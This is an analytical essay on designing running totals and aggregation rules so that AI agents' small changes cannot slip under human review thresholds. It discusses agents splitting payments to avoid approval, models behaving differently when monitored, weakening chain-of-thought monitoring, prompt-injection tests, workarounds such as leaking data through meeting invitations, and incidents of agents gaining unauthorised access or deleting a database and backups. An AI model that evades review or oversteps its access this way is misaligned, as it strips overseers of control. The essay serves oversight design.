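Suppose an AI agent that pays a company's bills makes several payments just below the amount that needs a manager's approval. The invoices may have been that size. Training may have rewarded the agent for finishing tasks, which it did more often when no approval was needed. Or the agent may have worked out that smaller payments avoid the manager's review. Only the last explanation comes close to the purpose that the ban on structuring requires, but the payment records would be the same in all three cases.

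Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, would assign liability without searching for an AI system's purpose. They start from the view that today's AI agents have no human-like intentions, so if liability depends on intention, a company might escape it by letting software do the work. They propose two remedies that are already common in law. One is to presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. The other is to hold the people who design, maintain and use the program to an objective standard, such as reasonable care, even where a human actor would be liable only for acting knowingly or on purpose. Under either remedy, people remain responsible, and replacing an employee with an AI agent does not lighten anyone's duty.

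Ayres and Balkin also explain that the law sometimes asks what a person actually intended because objective tests can catch innocent people and make others afraid to act. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, a case about online threats, the Supreme Court required prosecutors to show that the speaker understood the threatening effect of the words, because speakers who are unsure what counts as a threat may censor themselves. Ayres and Balkin conclude that this reasoning does not apply to an AI program, which has no liberty to protect and doesn't censor itself out of fear of prosecution.

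The worked examples are defamation and copyright. The first remedy, presuming that AI agents intend the foreseeable consequences of their actions, is a poor fit for thresholds, because a foreseeable consequence of any step below a threshold is that nobody reviews it. The law would have to presume that an agent banking a restaurant's $9,000 takings every evening meant to avoid a cash report, and an honest business would lose the protection that a purpose test is supposed to give. The second remedy works better because the company would have to show that it took reasonable care to notice when its agent's payments added up, without anyone having to find out why the agent made them.

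Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, answer Ayres and Balkin by name. They argue that courts have never needed to look inside a mind. Judges infer intent from conduct, and they convict corporations, which have no minds at all. In one experiment, Gervais and Nay gave an AI agent the job of building a working web server with a login system, then introduced failures such as missing software and corrupted files. In fifty trials the agent often changed its methods and sometimes gave up, but it never switched to a different objective. Courts treat that kind of persistence in people as a sign of purpose. The article lists five factors for deciding when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional:

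- how much initiative the system takes
- how persistently it pursues a goal
- whether its design leads people to rely on it
- how hard its behaviour is to explain
- how risky the setting is

Some recent incidents are hard to describe without words that imply purpose. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) uses the word "conspiracy" for an episode in which OpenAI's agents worked for several days to gain unauthorised access to computers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

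The two sides are closer than they sound, since both would let the law ascribe intent to an AI system and both leave people responsible. The experiment also doesn't test for evasion, because an agent that persists in paying invoices looks the same whether or not it is avoiding the manager. In Dennis Hastert's case, the telling evidence was that his withdrawals shrank after his bank asked about them. A company can look for a similar change in an AI agent by rerunning it on the same invoices with a different threshold, which is impossible with a bank customer. If the payments change with the threshold, the threshold is influencing them, regardless of whether machines have minds.

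The result would be less reliable if the agent behaved differently in a test. The UK's AI Security Institute has found that models sometimes behave differently when someone is monitoring them, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report.

### What written reasoning can show

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, which researchers call a chain of thought. If an agent writes that it is keeping a payment small so that nobody will check it, the company has better evidence of purpose than prosecutors have in most structuring cases. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends reading this text for "the intent to misbehave", but warns that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed and that the opportunity to monitor reasoning this way might not last. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* states that monitoring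 the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs.

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes finding out what steps a model took to reach an answer from finding out why it gave that answer. The second matters when an answer is harmless in itself but the reason for it is dangerous. This applies to changes split to stay below a threshold, because each change is harmless and only the reason for its size is suspicious.

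Evidence from 2026 suggests that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to how models reason. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported for the AI Security Institute, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. According to 凤凰网科技, the researchers tested models on mathematics problems without letting them write any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. A model that can do this much without writing may leave important steps out of its written reasoning.

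Recent models are also better at keeping specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute tested this only with explicit instructions and has no figures on how often models do it in ordinary use. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied the same two abilities at OpenAI. They call these abilities imperfect proxies, but expect models' reasoning to become harder to monitor as models grow more capable.

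*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) sets out five conditions that must all hold before anyone can rely on this kind of monitoring. A chain like this can be weak even if every link is fairly strong. If each condition had a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all five held would be:

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

An agent's written statement that it wanted to avoid review is therefore a good reason to combine its steps, but the absence of such a statement is only weak evidence that it had no such purpose. A running total doesn't depend on the agent's written reasoning, because it needs only a record of what the agent did.

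### Whose steps to count

The legal doctrines mostly add together steps taken by the same person. AI agents are not legal persons, so it is unclear how they could break the law, as O'Keefe (2025) points out in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* A company that sets its own approval rules can avoid this problem, because it can stop an agent's next change without deciding whether the agent had a legal duty.

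It is harder to tell where one AI agent ends and another begins. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) observe in *How to Count AIs* that AI systems can copy themselves, split, merge and "vanish at will", and that what looks like one agent is often several instances of more than one model. Anita Srinivasan (2026) describes systems in which a main agent divides a request among specialised agents, often built by different companies. She argues that the liability rules now being written assume a single agent. If ten agents each make a change of size 10, a separate running total for each agent never exceeds 10, although the changes add up to 100.

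Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied what happens to responsibility when agents divide work in this way. They compared a single agent with a team in which one project manager and eight coders all ran on the same model. One task was to build a tool that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a condition that the instructions described as fatal if missed. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The instructions asked for a tool that caught at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. The researchers made these goals incompatible on purpose. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so the tool had to treat at least 27. The average cost would then be at least:

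(27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445

The agents had to choose which goal to sacrifice, and teams sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for a team than for a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, but only 5 points and 1 point for the two least capable.

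Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished tool, to discover that it missed patients, and to fix the problem when they found it. Across all the models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team, but adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points. The researchers call this diffusion of responsibility. Each coder kept to its own module, as its instructions normally require, and no agent checked the whole tool.

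Having agents review each other's modules did not reliably help, even with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. The best remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and put one agent in charge of the finished tool's safety, with authority to change any part of the tool.

The evidence is weaker for a second task, a news recommender. The gap there was only 3 points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 for the other models, and the three behaviours consistently helped to explain it for only one model. The study covered only Anthropic's models. It is also not evidence of splitting, because none of its agents faced a review threshold. But the harm was in the combined product, which is a good reason not to count or review agents one at a time.

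One alternative is to count changes by the system they affect. Every change to a payroll system would go into one total, whichever agent made it, much as a cap covers all the waste in a river. A payroll system is easier to manage than a river because it usually has a single owner, who can pay for the review and decide which change to undo. The owner also controls the records, whereas a bank cannot see deposits at other banks. Someone still has to decide where the system ends, which may be as difficult as finding the logical end of a road in a city.

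Supervisors could also add up changes by who benefits from them. Banks already add up cash handled on behalf of the same customer, and merger law attributes shares to whoever benefits from owning them. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) describes a proposal that would make this easier for AI agents, which would act through a new kind of company with human owners, public ownership records and identifiable assets. Counting by beneficiary would catch small changes that one firm's agents make to many systems, which a total for each system would miss. But it would miss small changes that many firms' agents make to one shared system, so supervisors may need both counts.

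### More changes than people can read

Link tests and cumulative-effects reviews assume that someone has time to think about each step. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows how quickly that assumption can fail. The researchers studied a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer (a pull request is a proposed change to code). The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. To estimate AI's effect, they compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use it with the change over the same months among colleagues whose use stayed the same.

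Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. AI use probably explains about a 1.5-fold increase, and possibly the whole doubling. The company's total volume grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as much to review. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a reviewer's written comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

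The percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 pull requests before, there were about 310 afterwards. People reviewed 89 of the original 100 and about 211 of the 310. The number of reviews more than doubled, but the number of changes that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The first premise of the argument by analogy, that people hold a veto, is weaker when so many approvals come without comment.

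A target that counts pull requests gives developers a reason to split their work, just as a threshold does. He and colleagues looked for such splitting in their study and did not find it. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell by nine percentage points. An incentive to split does not always lead to splitting, although these were people using AI tools to reach a target, not AI agents subject to a review threshold.

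The company may be unusual, since it put no limit on spending on AI tools and developers chose when to start using them. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so there is no sign of a sudden fall in quality, but this measure would miss slower damage. Reviewers elsewhere are under pressure too. In a survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), most respondents said that AI-written pull requests had increased the volume of work and changed what they expected authors to explain.

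Counting can keep up with this volume, as it does at American banks, but judging which changes are linked cannot, because 1,000 changes form 499,500 pairs that might be connected (1,000 × 999 / 2). Other AI systems could do the first sorting, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes using one AI agent to monitor another as already typical. That saves human time but adds another system that people have to check. He et al. advise companies to decide in advance which changes may go through without human review, and to keep track of the code that people no longer read. An aggregation rule should also limit what it sends to people, because doubling the number of reviews at a company like this one might mainly produce more approvals without comment.

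Look-back periods also need adjusting. The 180-day period in merger law reflects how long companies take to negotiate a deal. A team of agents may make more changes in a day than a department used to make in 180 days, so counting all changes since the last review makes more sense than counting those within a fixed number of days.

### Steps that nobody planned

When a manager agent divides a task among other agents, its instructions record the plan. Supervisors can therefore identify the plan more easily than the court in *King Enterprises*, which had to infer one from the timing of a merger. Steps spread across many tasks and users may not follow any plan, as when a manager decides on each step only after seeing the previous one.

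Kulveit and colleagues describe an extreme version in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that even incremental AI development could erode people's influence over the systems society depends on, to the point of an existential catastrophe. Ordinary trends and incentives could be enough to cause this, without hostile AI or a sudden breakthrough. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents.

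If Kulveit and colleagues are right, tests of purpose, commitment and intended result would all miss the most important case. A running total kept by one company would miss it too, because thousands of companies and governments make the decisions. Kulveit and colleagues call for international coordination and comprehensive regulation, which go far beyond an approval rule.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this scenario and a similar one by Kasirzadeh because accounts of this type assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people steadily lose influence. This is a serious objection to the scenario as a forecast. People who lose jobs or authority may vote, strike or go to court, and a forecaster has to explain why none of this interrupts the process. The objection matters less for designing approval rules, since unplanned steps can add up to serious harm long before a catastrophe,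 as they did in the coastal marshes of New England.

### Whether the changes can be added up

A running total works only if each step has a measurable size and the combined size of any two steps equals the sum of their sizes. Money meets this condition, but a company's total budget can stay the same while money moves within it. For example, ten transfers of $5,000 from the audit department to the marketing department take $50,000 from the auditors without changing the total. Supervisors would have to count what each department gained or lost as well as the company's net spending.

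Software has no unit for adding up changes that works as well as the dollar does for money. Lines are easy to count, but a thousand new lines of documentation may matter less than one line that changes a payment limit. Counting pull requests is no better. He et al. stress that none of their checks measures how much the added code accomplishes.

Rules are harder still, because their effects depend on each other. Suppose one change lets a purchasing agent choose suppliers and another lets it approve their bills. Each might be acceptable alone, but together they remove a check that auditors normally insist on. In general:

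effect of both = effect of the first + effect of the second + interaction

Amounts of money do not interact when added together, but most of the two purchasing rules' combined effect comes from their interaction, which no record of their separate sizes would reveal.

Supervisors can often avoid adding up the sizes of individual changes by testing the whole system against a fixed baseline, as FDA-approved plans for medical software can require. For example, the owner of the sepsis tool could run every new version on the same 100 patients and compare it with the last approved version. This works only for qualities that have a test. A company's purchasing rules have no such test, so a person would have to compare the current rules with the last approved set and decide whether to approve the differences.

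## A worked aggregation rule for changes proposed by AI systems

Suppose a company lets AI agents change its software, permissions and internal rules, and its staff must approve large changes but not small ones. The rule below combines parts of the legal doctrines to deal with small changes that add up. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are arbitrary. Someone other than the agent that proposes a change gives it a score from 1 to 10 for the harm it could do. A change that scores 10 needs a full review on its own. Smaller changes take effect immediately, subject to five provisions:

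1. Each system has a running total of the scores of all changes to it, whichever agent makes them. A change that would bring the total to 10 or more has to wait for a full review. This follows merger notification, where shares the buyer already holds count toward the threshold.
2. If one change would be useless without another, the two count as one, with a single score for their joint effect. This is the link test from environmental review. For example, an agent might create an account in the payment system and then, in the staff directory, give that account its powers. Each change might score 2 alone, but together they let someone new release money.
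3. The running total covers every change since the last full review, and reviewers compare the system with the version approved then. The total then returns to zero. FDA uses this baseline for changes to medical devices.
4. Staff can approve a plan for routine changes in advance. Changes that follow the plan and pass its tests do not count toward the total. This idea also comes from FDA.
5. Staff may count any changes together, whatever their scores and whichever systems they affect, if the combined change would have needed approval. This is the FTC's avoidance rule, Rule 801.90, without the need to prove a purpose.

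An agent's purpose is hard to prove, and not requiring that proof does less harm here than it would in merger law, because the only consequence is a review. To stop staff from using the fifth provision whenever they feel uneasy, the company could require them to write down the combined effect that worries them.

### Sixty changes in thirty days

Over 30 days, agents make 60 changes, each with a score of 2. Twelve alter who may authorise payments, and the other 48 each affect a different, unrelated system. Assume that no changes are linked and that there is no advance plan yet.

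If the company kept one total for everything, the sixty changes would add up to 120 points and require twelve full reviews (120 / 10), one at every fifth change. If the payment changes were evenly spread, each review would cover one of them and four unrelated changes, so the staff would never see two payment changes together.

With a separate total for each system, the payment system accumulates 24 points in all. The fifth and tenth payment changes each bring its total to 10, so there are two reviews, and the last two changes carry 4 points forward. The other systems have 2 points each and need no review. Each review covers five changes to the payment system, so a reviewer can see what the changes are leading to.

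The reduction from twelve reviews to two is partly temporary. If agents change the same 48 systems once a month, each system's total reaches 10 in the fifth month, and 48 reviews fall due at once. The payment system needs another twelve over the five months, which makes 60 reviews, the same number a single total would have required. Separate totals make reviews more useful, but the advance plan is needed to reduce their number. If the plan covers the changes to 40 of the 48 systems, only 20 reviews are needed over the five months.

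### Limits already in use

Limits on agents' spending come closest to a running total. Fireblocks' *x402 agent spending controls*, a guide for companies whose agents pay in digital currency, recommends a cap on each payment, an hourly or daily total, and a human approver for large amounts. A daily total has the same gap here as it does for cash deposits. Cloudflare lets companies give each agent a separate budget for using AI models, so ten agents can together spend ten times as much as one. It records the cost of a request only after completing it, so simultaneous requests can briefly exceed the limit.

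The same thing could happen with changes to the payment system. Suppose the total is 6 and three agents each propose a change scoring 2. If all three check the total before any change is counted, each finds that its change would bring the total only to 8 and goes ahead. The total is then 12, and nobody has reviewed any of the changes. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) proposes a shared ledger that checks the total and reserves the amount in one operation before an agent acts. The first agent's reservation would bring the total to 8, and the ledger would stop the second agent.

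Wei and Xiong also identify a gap in budgets for single tasks. If each task has a budget of B, someone who splits a goal into n tasks can use n × B. They propose closing the gap with a rolling total across all tasks for the person or company the agents work for. The illustrative rule instead keeps a total for each system. Wei and Xiong provide a design with proofs but have not yet measured it in operation.

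*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) tested running totals in a system developed largely at the AI search company Perplexity. The system enforces limits in the user's request, such as a maximum of three emails, and compares counts of an agent's actions with those from harmless past runs of similar tasks. The tests used documents with hidden instructions meant to hijack the agent. On one set of tasks, adding the user's limits to checks on single actions cut the rate of successful attacks from 22.4% to 9.1%. With a list of permitted tools also in place, the comparison with past runs cut the rate from 5.9% to 1.4%, although agents also completed fewer tasks while under attack. On another set, the comparison with past runs made no difference to the rate of successful attacks.

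These results are good evidence that checking totals can stop harm that checks on single actions miss. But RATION would do less about harm that builds up slowly, because its totals cover only one task. When an agent exceeds a threshold based on past behaviour, the system asks it to reconsider and then raises the threshold by half. A threshold of 10 would rise to about 34 after three such interventions, without any person reviewing the work. Du and colleagues suggest that a company could have the system ask the user instead.

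Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an automated check that decides whether each action can go ahead. If the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Because this rule counts only blocked actions, a long series of small changes that the check allows would never trigger it.

A company can also require review of every change to its most important systems. In March 2026 NDTV, citing Business Insider, reported that Amazon had responded to outages by requiring, for 90 days, two reviews and written documentation for changes to 335 critical systems. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it had not introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI, and that only one of the incidents involved AI tools. Like Australia's merger rule for its two big supermarket chains, the reported rule needs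 no running total. It would suit payment permissions if agents seldom changed them.

Many developers have no such limits. Of the 35 developers of AI agents in *The Perils of Agency* (2026), seven had users confirm or revise an agent's actions, and three stopped agents that ran over their expected time or budget.

### How the rule can fail

The rule depends on accurate scores. Suppose one of the twelve payment changes lets a single manager approve payments that used to need two signatures, and it is scored 2 when it should have been scored 10. It takes effect immediately, and nobody reviews it until the total reaches the threshold. Changes that look routine can do great damage. In *When nobody checks the work*, Roda describes two failures in mid-November 2026. Microsoft's cloud office services went down worldwide for about a day, and the next day American aviation authorities stopped all departing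 flights for over four hours. A routine change caused each failure, though nobody has linked either to AI.

People also disagree about what is risky. When reviewers labelled 125 agent actions for *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), their agreement was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *AURA* (2025) proposes scoring each action on several kinds of risk and storing past scores for reuse, which should make scores more consistent but not necessarily right. A simpler protection is a minimum score for sensitive subjects. If every change to payment authority scored at least 5, the twelve changes would total at least 60 points and need at least six reviews.

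Staff could also rescore a random sample of six of the sixty changes. If only one change had a bad score, the sample would include it just 10% of the time. But if the scorer had underrated all twelve payment changes, the sample would include at least one of them about 75% of the time.

A careless review can do more harm than none, because it resets the total to zero and moves the baseline to a version that nobody has examined. Anthropic reports that users of its coding tool approve 97% of permission prompts. In a study for the company, 1,053 paid testers each saw one plainly dangerous command among ordinary prompts, and only 13.6% stopped it. The share who stopped it fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than real users would, but the problem also appears in real use. *Don't Let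 AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents damaging files. Of these, 80 involved users who had let the agent act without asking, and 31 involved prompts that did not show what a command would do to the files.

The company can approve a change without resetting the total. A reviewer who looks only at the fifth payment change may approve it, but the total stays at 10, so the sixth change also needs a review. The total returns to zero only when someone has examined the whole series and recorded its combined effect. The company could also keep a second total, which ordinary reviews do not reset, with a threshold of 30. The fifteenth payment change would reach that threshold early in the second month, and a different reviewer would then compare the system with the original version.

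Separate totals also miss harm that is spread across systems. Suppose agents make twelve changes, each giving the same agent access to one more system. No system's total is above 2, but the agent might now be able to edit suppliers' bank details in one system and release payments in another. Several agents can produce a similar result. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) warns that one agent may read sensitive data and a later one may write it somewhere the company's policy forbids, although each action looks reasonable alone. The link test doesn't help if every change is useful by itself. A second set of totals, for whoever gains access, would give the agent that gained access to twelve systems 24 points, which would require two reviews.

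Software can also look for such connections. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a report and later asks to send the report to the auditor, which looks harmless. The paper's monitor records which files an agent made from which others. It detected 69 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, compared with 48 without the records of where files came from and 16 without any cumulative record. The monitor is close to an automated link test, but it needs good records and detected only 51 violations when the records were incomplete.

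Finally, an early change may make later ones hard to refuse. Suppose the first payment change moves the list of authorised staff to new software. It scores 2 because nobody's powers change. By the fifth change, other programs depend on the new software, so reversing the move would take 200 hours of work and finishing it would take 20. Reviewers who would have refused the move at the start now have a good reason to approve the rest, as the Forest Service would have had with its timber sales once the road was built. The score should therefore reflect how hard a change would be to reverse once the changes likely to follow it have been made. If reversing it would be very hard, the change should score 10, and the same review should cover the later steps. Wei and Xiong would likewise require fresh human approval for anything irreversible.

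### Holding, reviewing and reversing

The fifth payment change would bring the total to 10, so the first remedy is to hold it and any later changes to the payment system. This disrupts little work, since agents can keep working on the other 48 systems. However, the first four changes are still in effect.

Next, someone has to review the whole series. Hossain and colleagues studied how to present one to a reviewer. They asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse actions proposed by agents, half of which broke the user's instructions. With an ordinary prompt, people approved 55% of the harmful actions. When they saw the exact action, the original instructions and a chronological log of events, they approved 32.5%. When they saw the same facts with a statement of their combined effect, they approved 24.2%. The improvement over the ordinary prompt is large, but the benefit of the statement over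 the log is uncertain, and the statement made no difference when a violation depended on several connected steps. For the payment system, a list of who could authorise what at the last full review and who can now would probably help.

The fuller screen raised the typical decision time from 16 seconds to 33. The extra 17 seconds hardly matter for two reviews a month, but they would matter for hundreds of prompts a day.

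If the reviewers object to the series, the company has to reverse it. By the time the total reaches the threshold, the first four changes, with 8 of the 10 points, have already taken effect. If nobody can undo them, the reviewers can veto only the last 2 points. So the company needs a copy of the approved version, a log of every change and a tested way to undo each one, starting with the first change.

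Agents should not be able to alter any of these. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes an April 2026 incident at PocketOS, whose software serves car rental companies. A coding agent doing a routine task hit a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found the access it needed in an unrelated file and deleted the company's main database and the backups. Thirty hours later, the founder was still working to restore service.

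Undoing a change may not undo its consequences. The company can take away a manager's new power to authorise payments, but it may not get back money the manager has already sent. Faye (2026) similarly points out in *Human in the loop is not yet an AI agent recovery plan* that restoring an agent does not reverse the transactions it has touched. In a small survey she reports of 25 technology and security leaders, only four had tested their response to an incident involving AI, and eleven admitted gaps in their ability to reconstruct what agents had done. One precaution is to make small changes provisional. Until the next full review, the payment system could delay large payments authorised by anyone who has gained that power since the last review.

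### Whether reviewers will be flooded

One objection is that the rule will produce more reviews than people can do properly. *Oversight Has a Capacity* argues that a safeguard that sends a person five hundred actions a day can be less safe than one that sends five, because tired reviewers approve without looking. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "oversight saturation" and warns that it can set in long before anything visibly fails. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft has argued for sending people only higher-impact or uncertain actions, and Perplexity and Anthropic consider approval fatigue a core weakness. Cash-reporting rules raise a similar concern, because banks file millions of reports under them.

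The rule mostly replaces many small decisions with a few larger ones. Asking staff about every change would interrupt them sixty times in the first month, while under the rule they would do two full reviews. With the advance plan, the average over five months is four reviews a month. People may also take larger decisions more seriously. Users of Anthropic's tool reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of single actions, although a plan also contains more to disagree with.

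The objection still applies when agents work faster than expected. If more reviews fall due than the staff can do well, the agents should wait, because careless reviews would reset the totals without properly checking the changes. Waiting gives up some of the speed that made agents attractive, and managers will be tempted to raise the threshold instead. Singapore's framework for AI agents, which Baker McKenzie (2026) dates to 22 January 2026, addresses part of this risk. IMDA, the government body behind it, advises organisations to require approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions and to audit human oversight regularly.

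### Whether agents will work around the measure

Another objection is that agents will find low-scoring changes that achieve the same result, whether or not they intend to evade review. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that needs approval to send email outside the company. The agent instead schedules a meeting with an outside participant and puts the information in the invitation.

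The proposed solution is to attach the approval to what an action does, in this case sending information outside, rather than to the tool's name. In the payment example, any change that lets someone new release money could likewise get the same minimum score, whether the agent edits a list of managers, creates a new role or shares a password. Someone still has to foresee which effects matter and recognise them in unfamiliar forms.

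A company can also give the agent an avoidance rule. *SIGMA* (2026), a paper on training models to follow a written specification, includes an instruction not to split a prohibited action into parts that each look compliant. This may discourage deliberate splitting, but an agent that never planned to split a change could obey the instruction and still make small changes that together pass the threshold. The instruction also concerns prohibited actions, so it may not cover an action that is allowed with approval.

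Random full reviews are harder to work around because they do not depend on the score. If staff pick one of the 49 systems at random each month, each system has about a 22% chance of a review within a year. That chance alone is too low to protect the payment system, but staff can pick sensitive systems more often. When a random review finds a harmful change with a low score, staff can correct the score for that kind of change and recalculate the other systems' totals.
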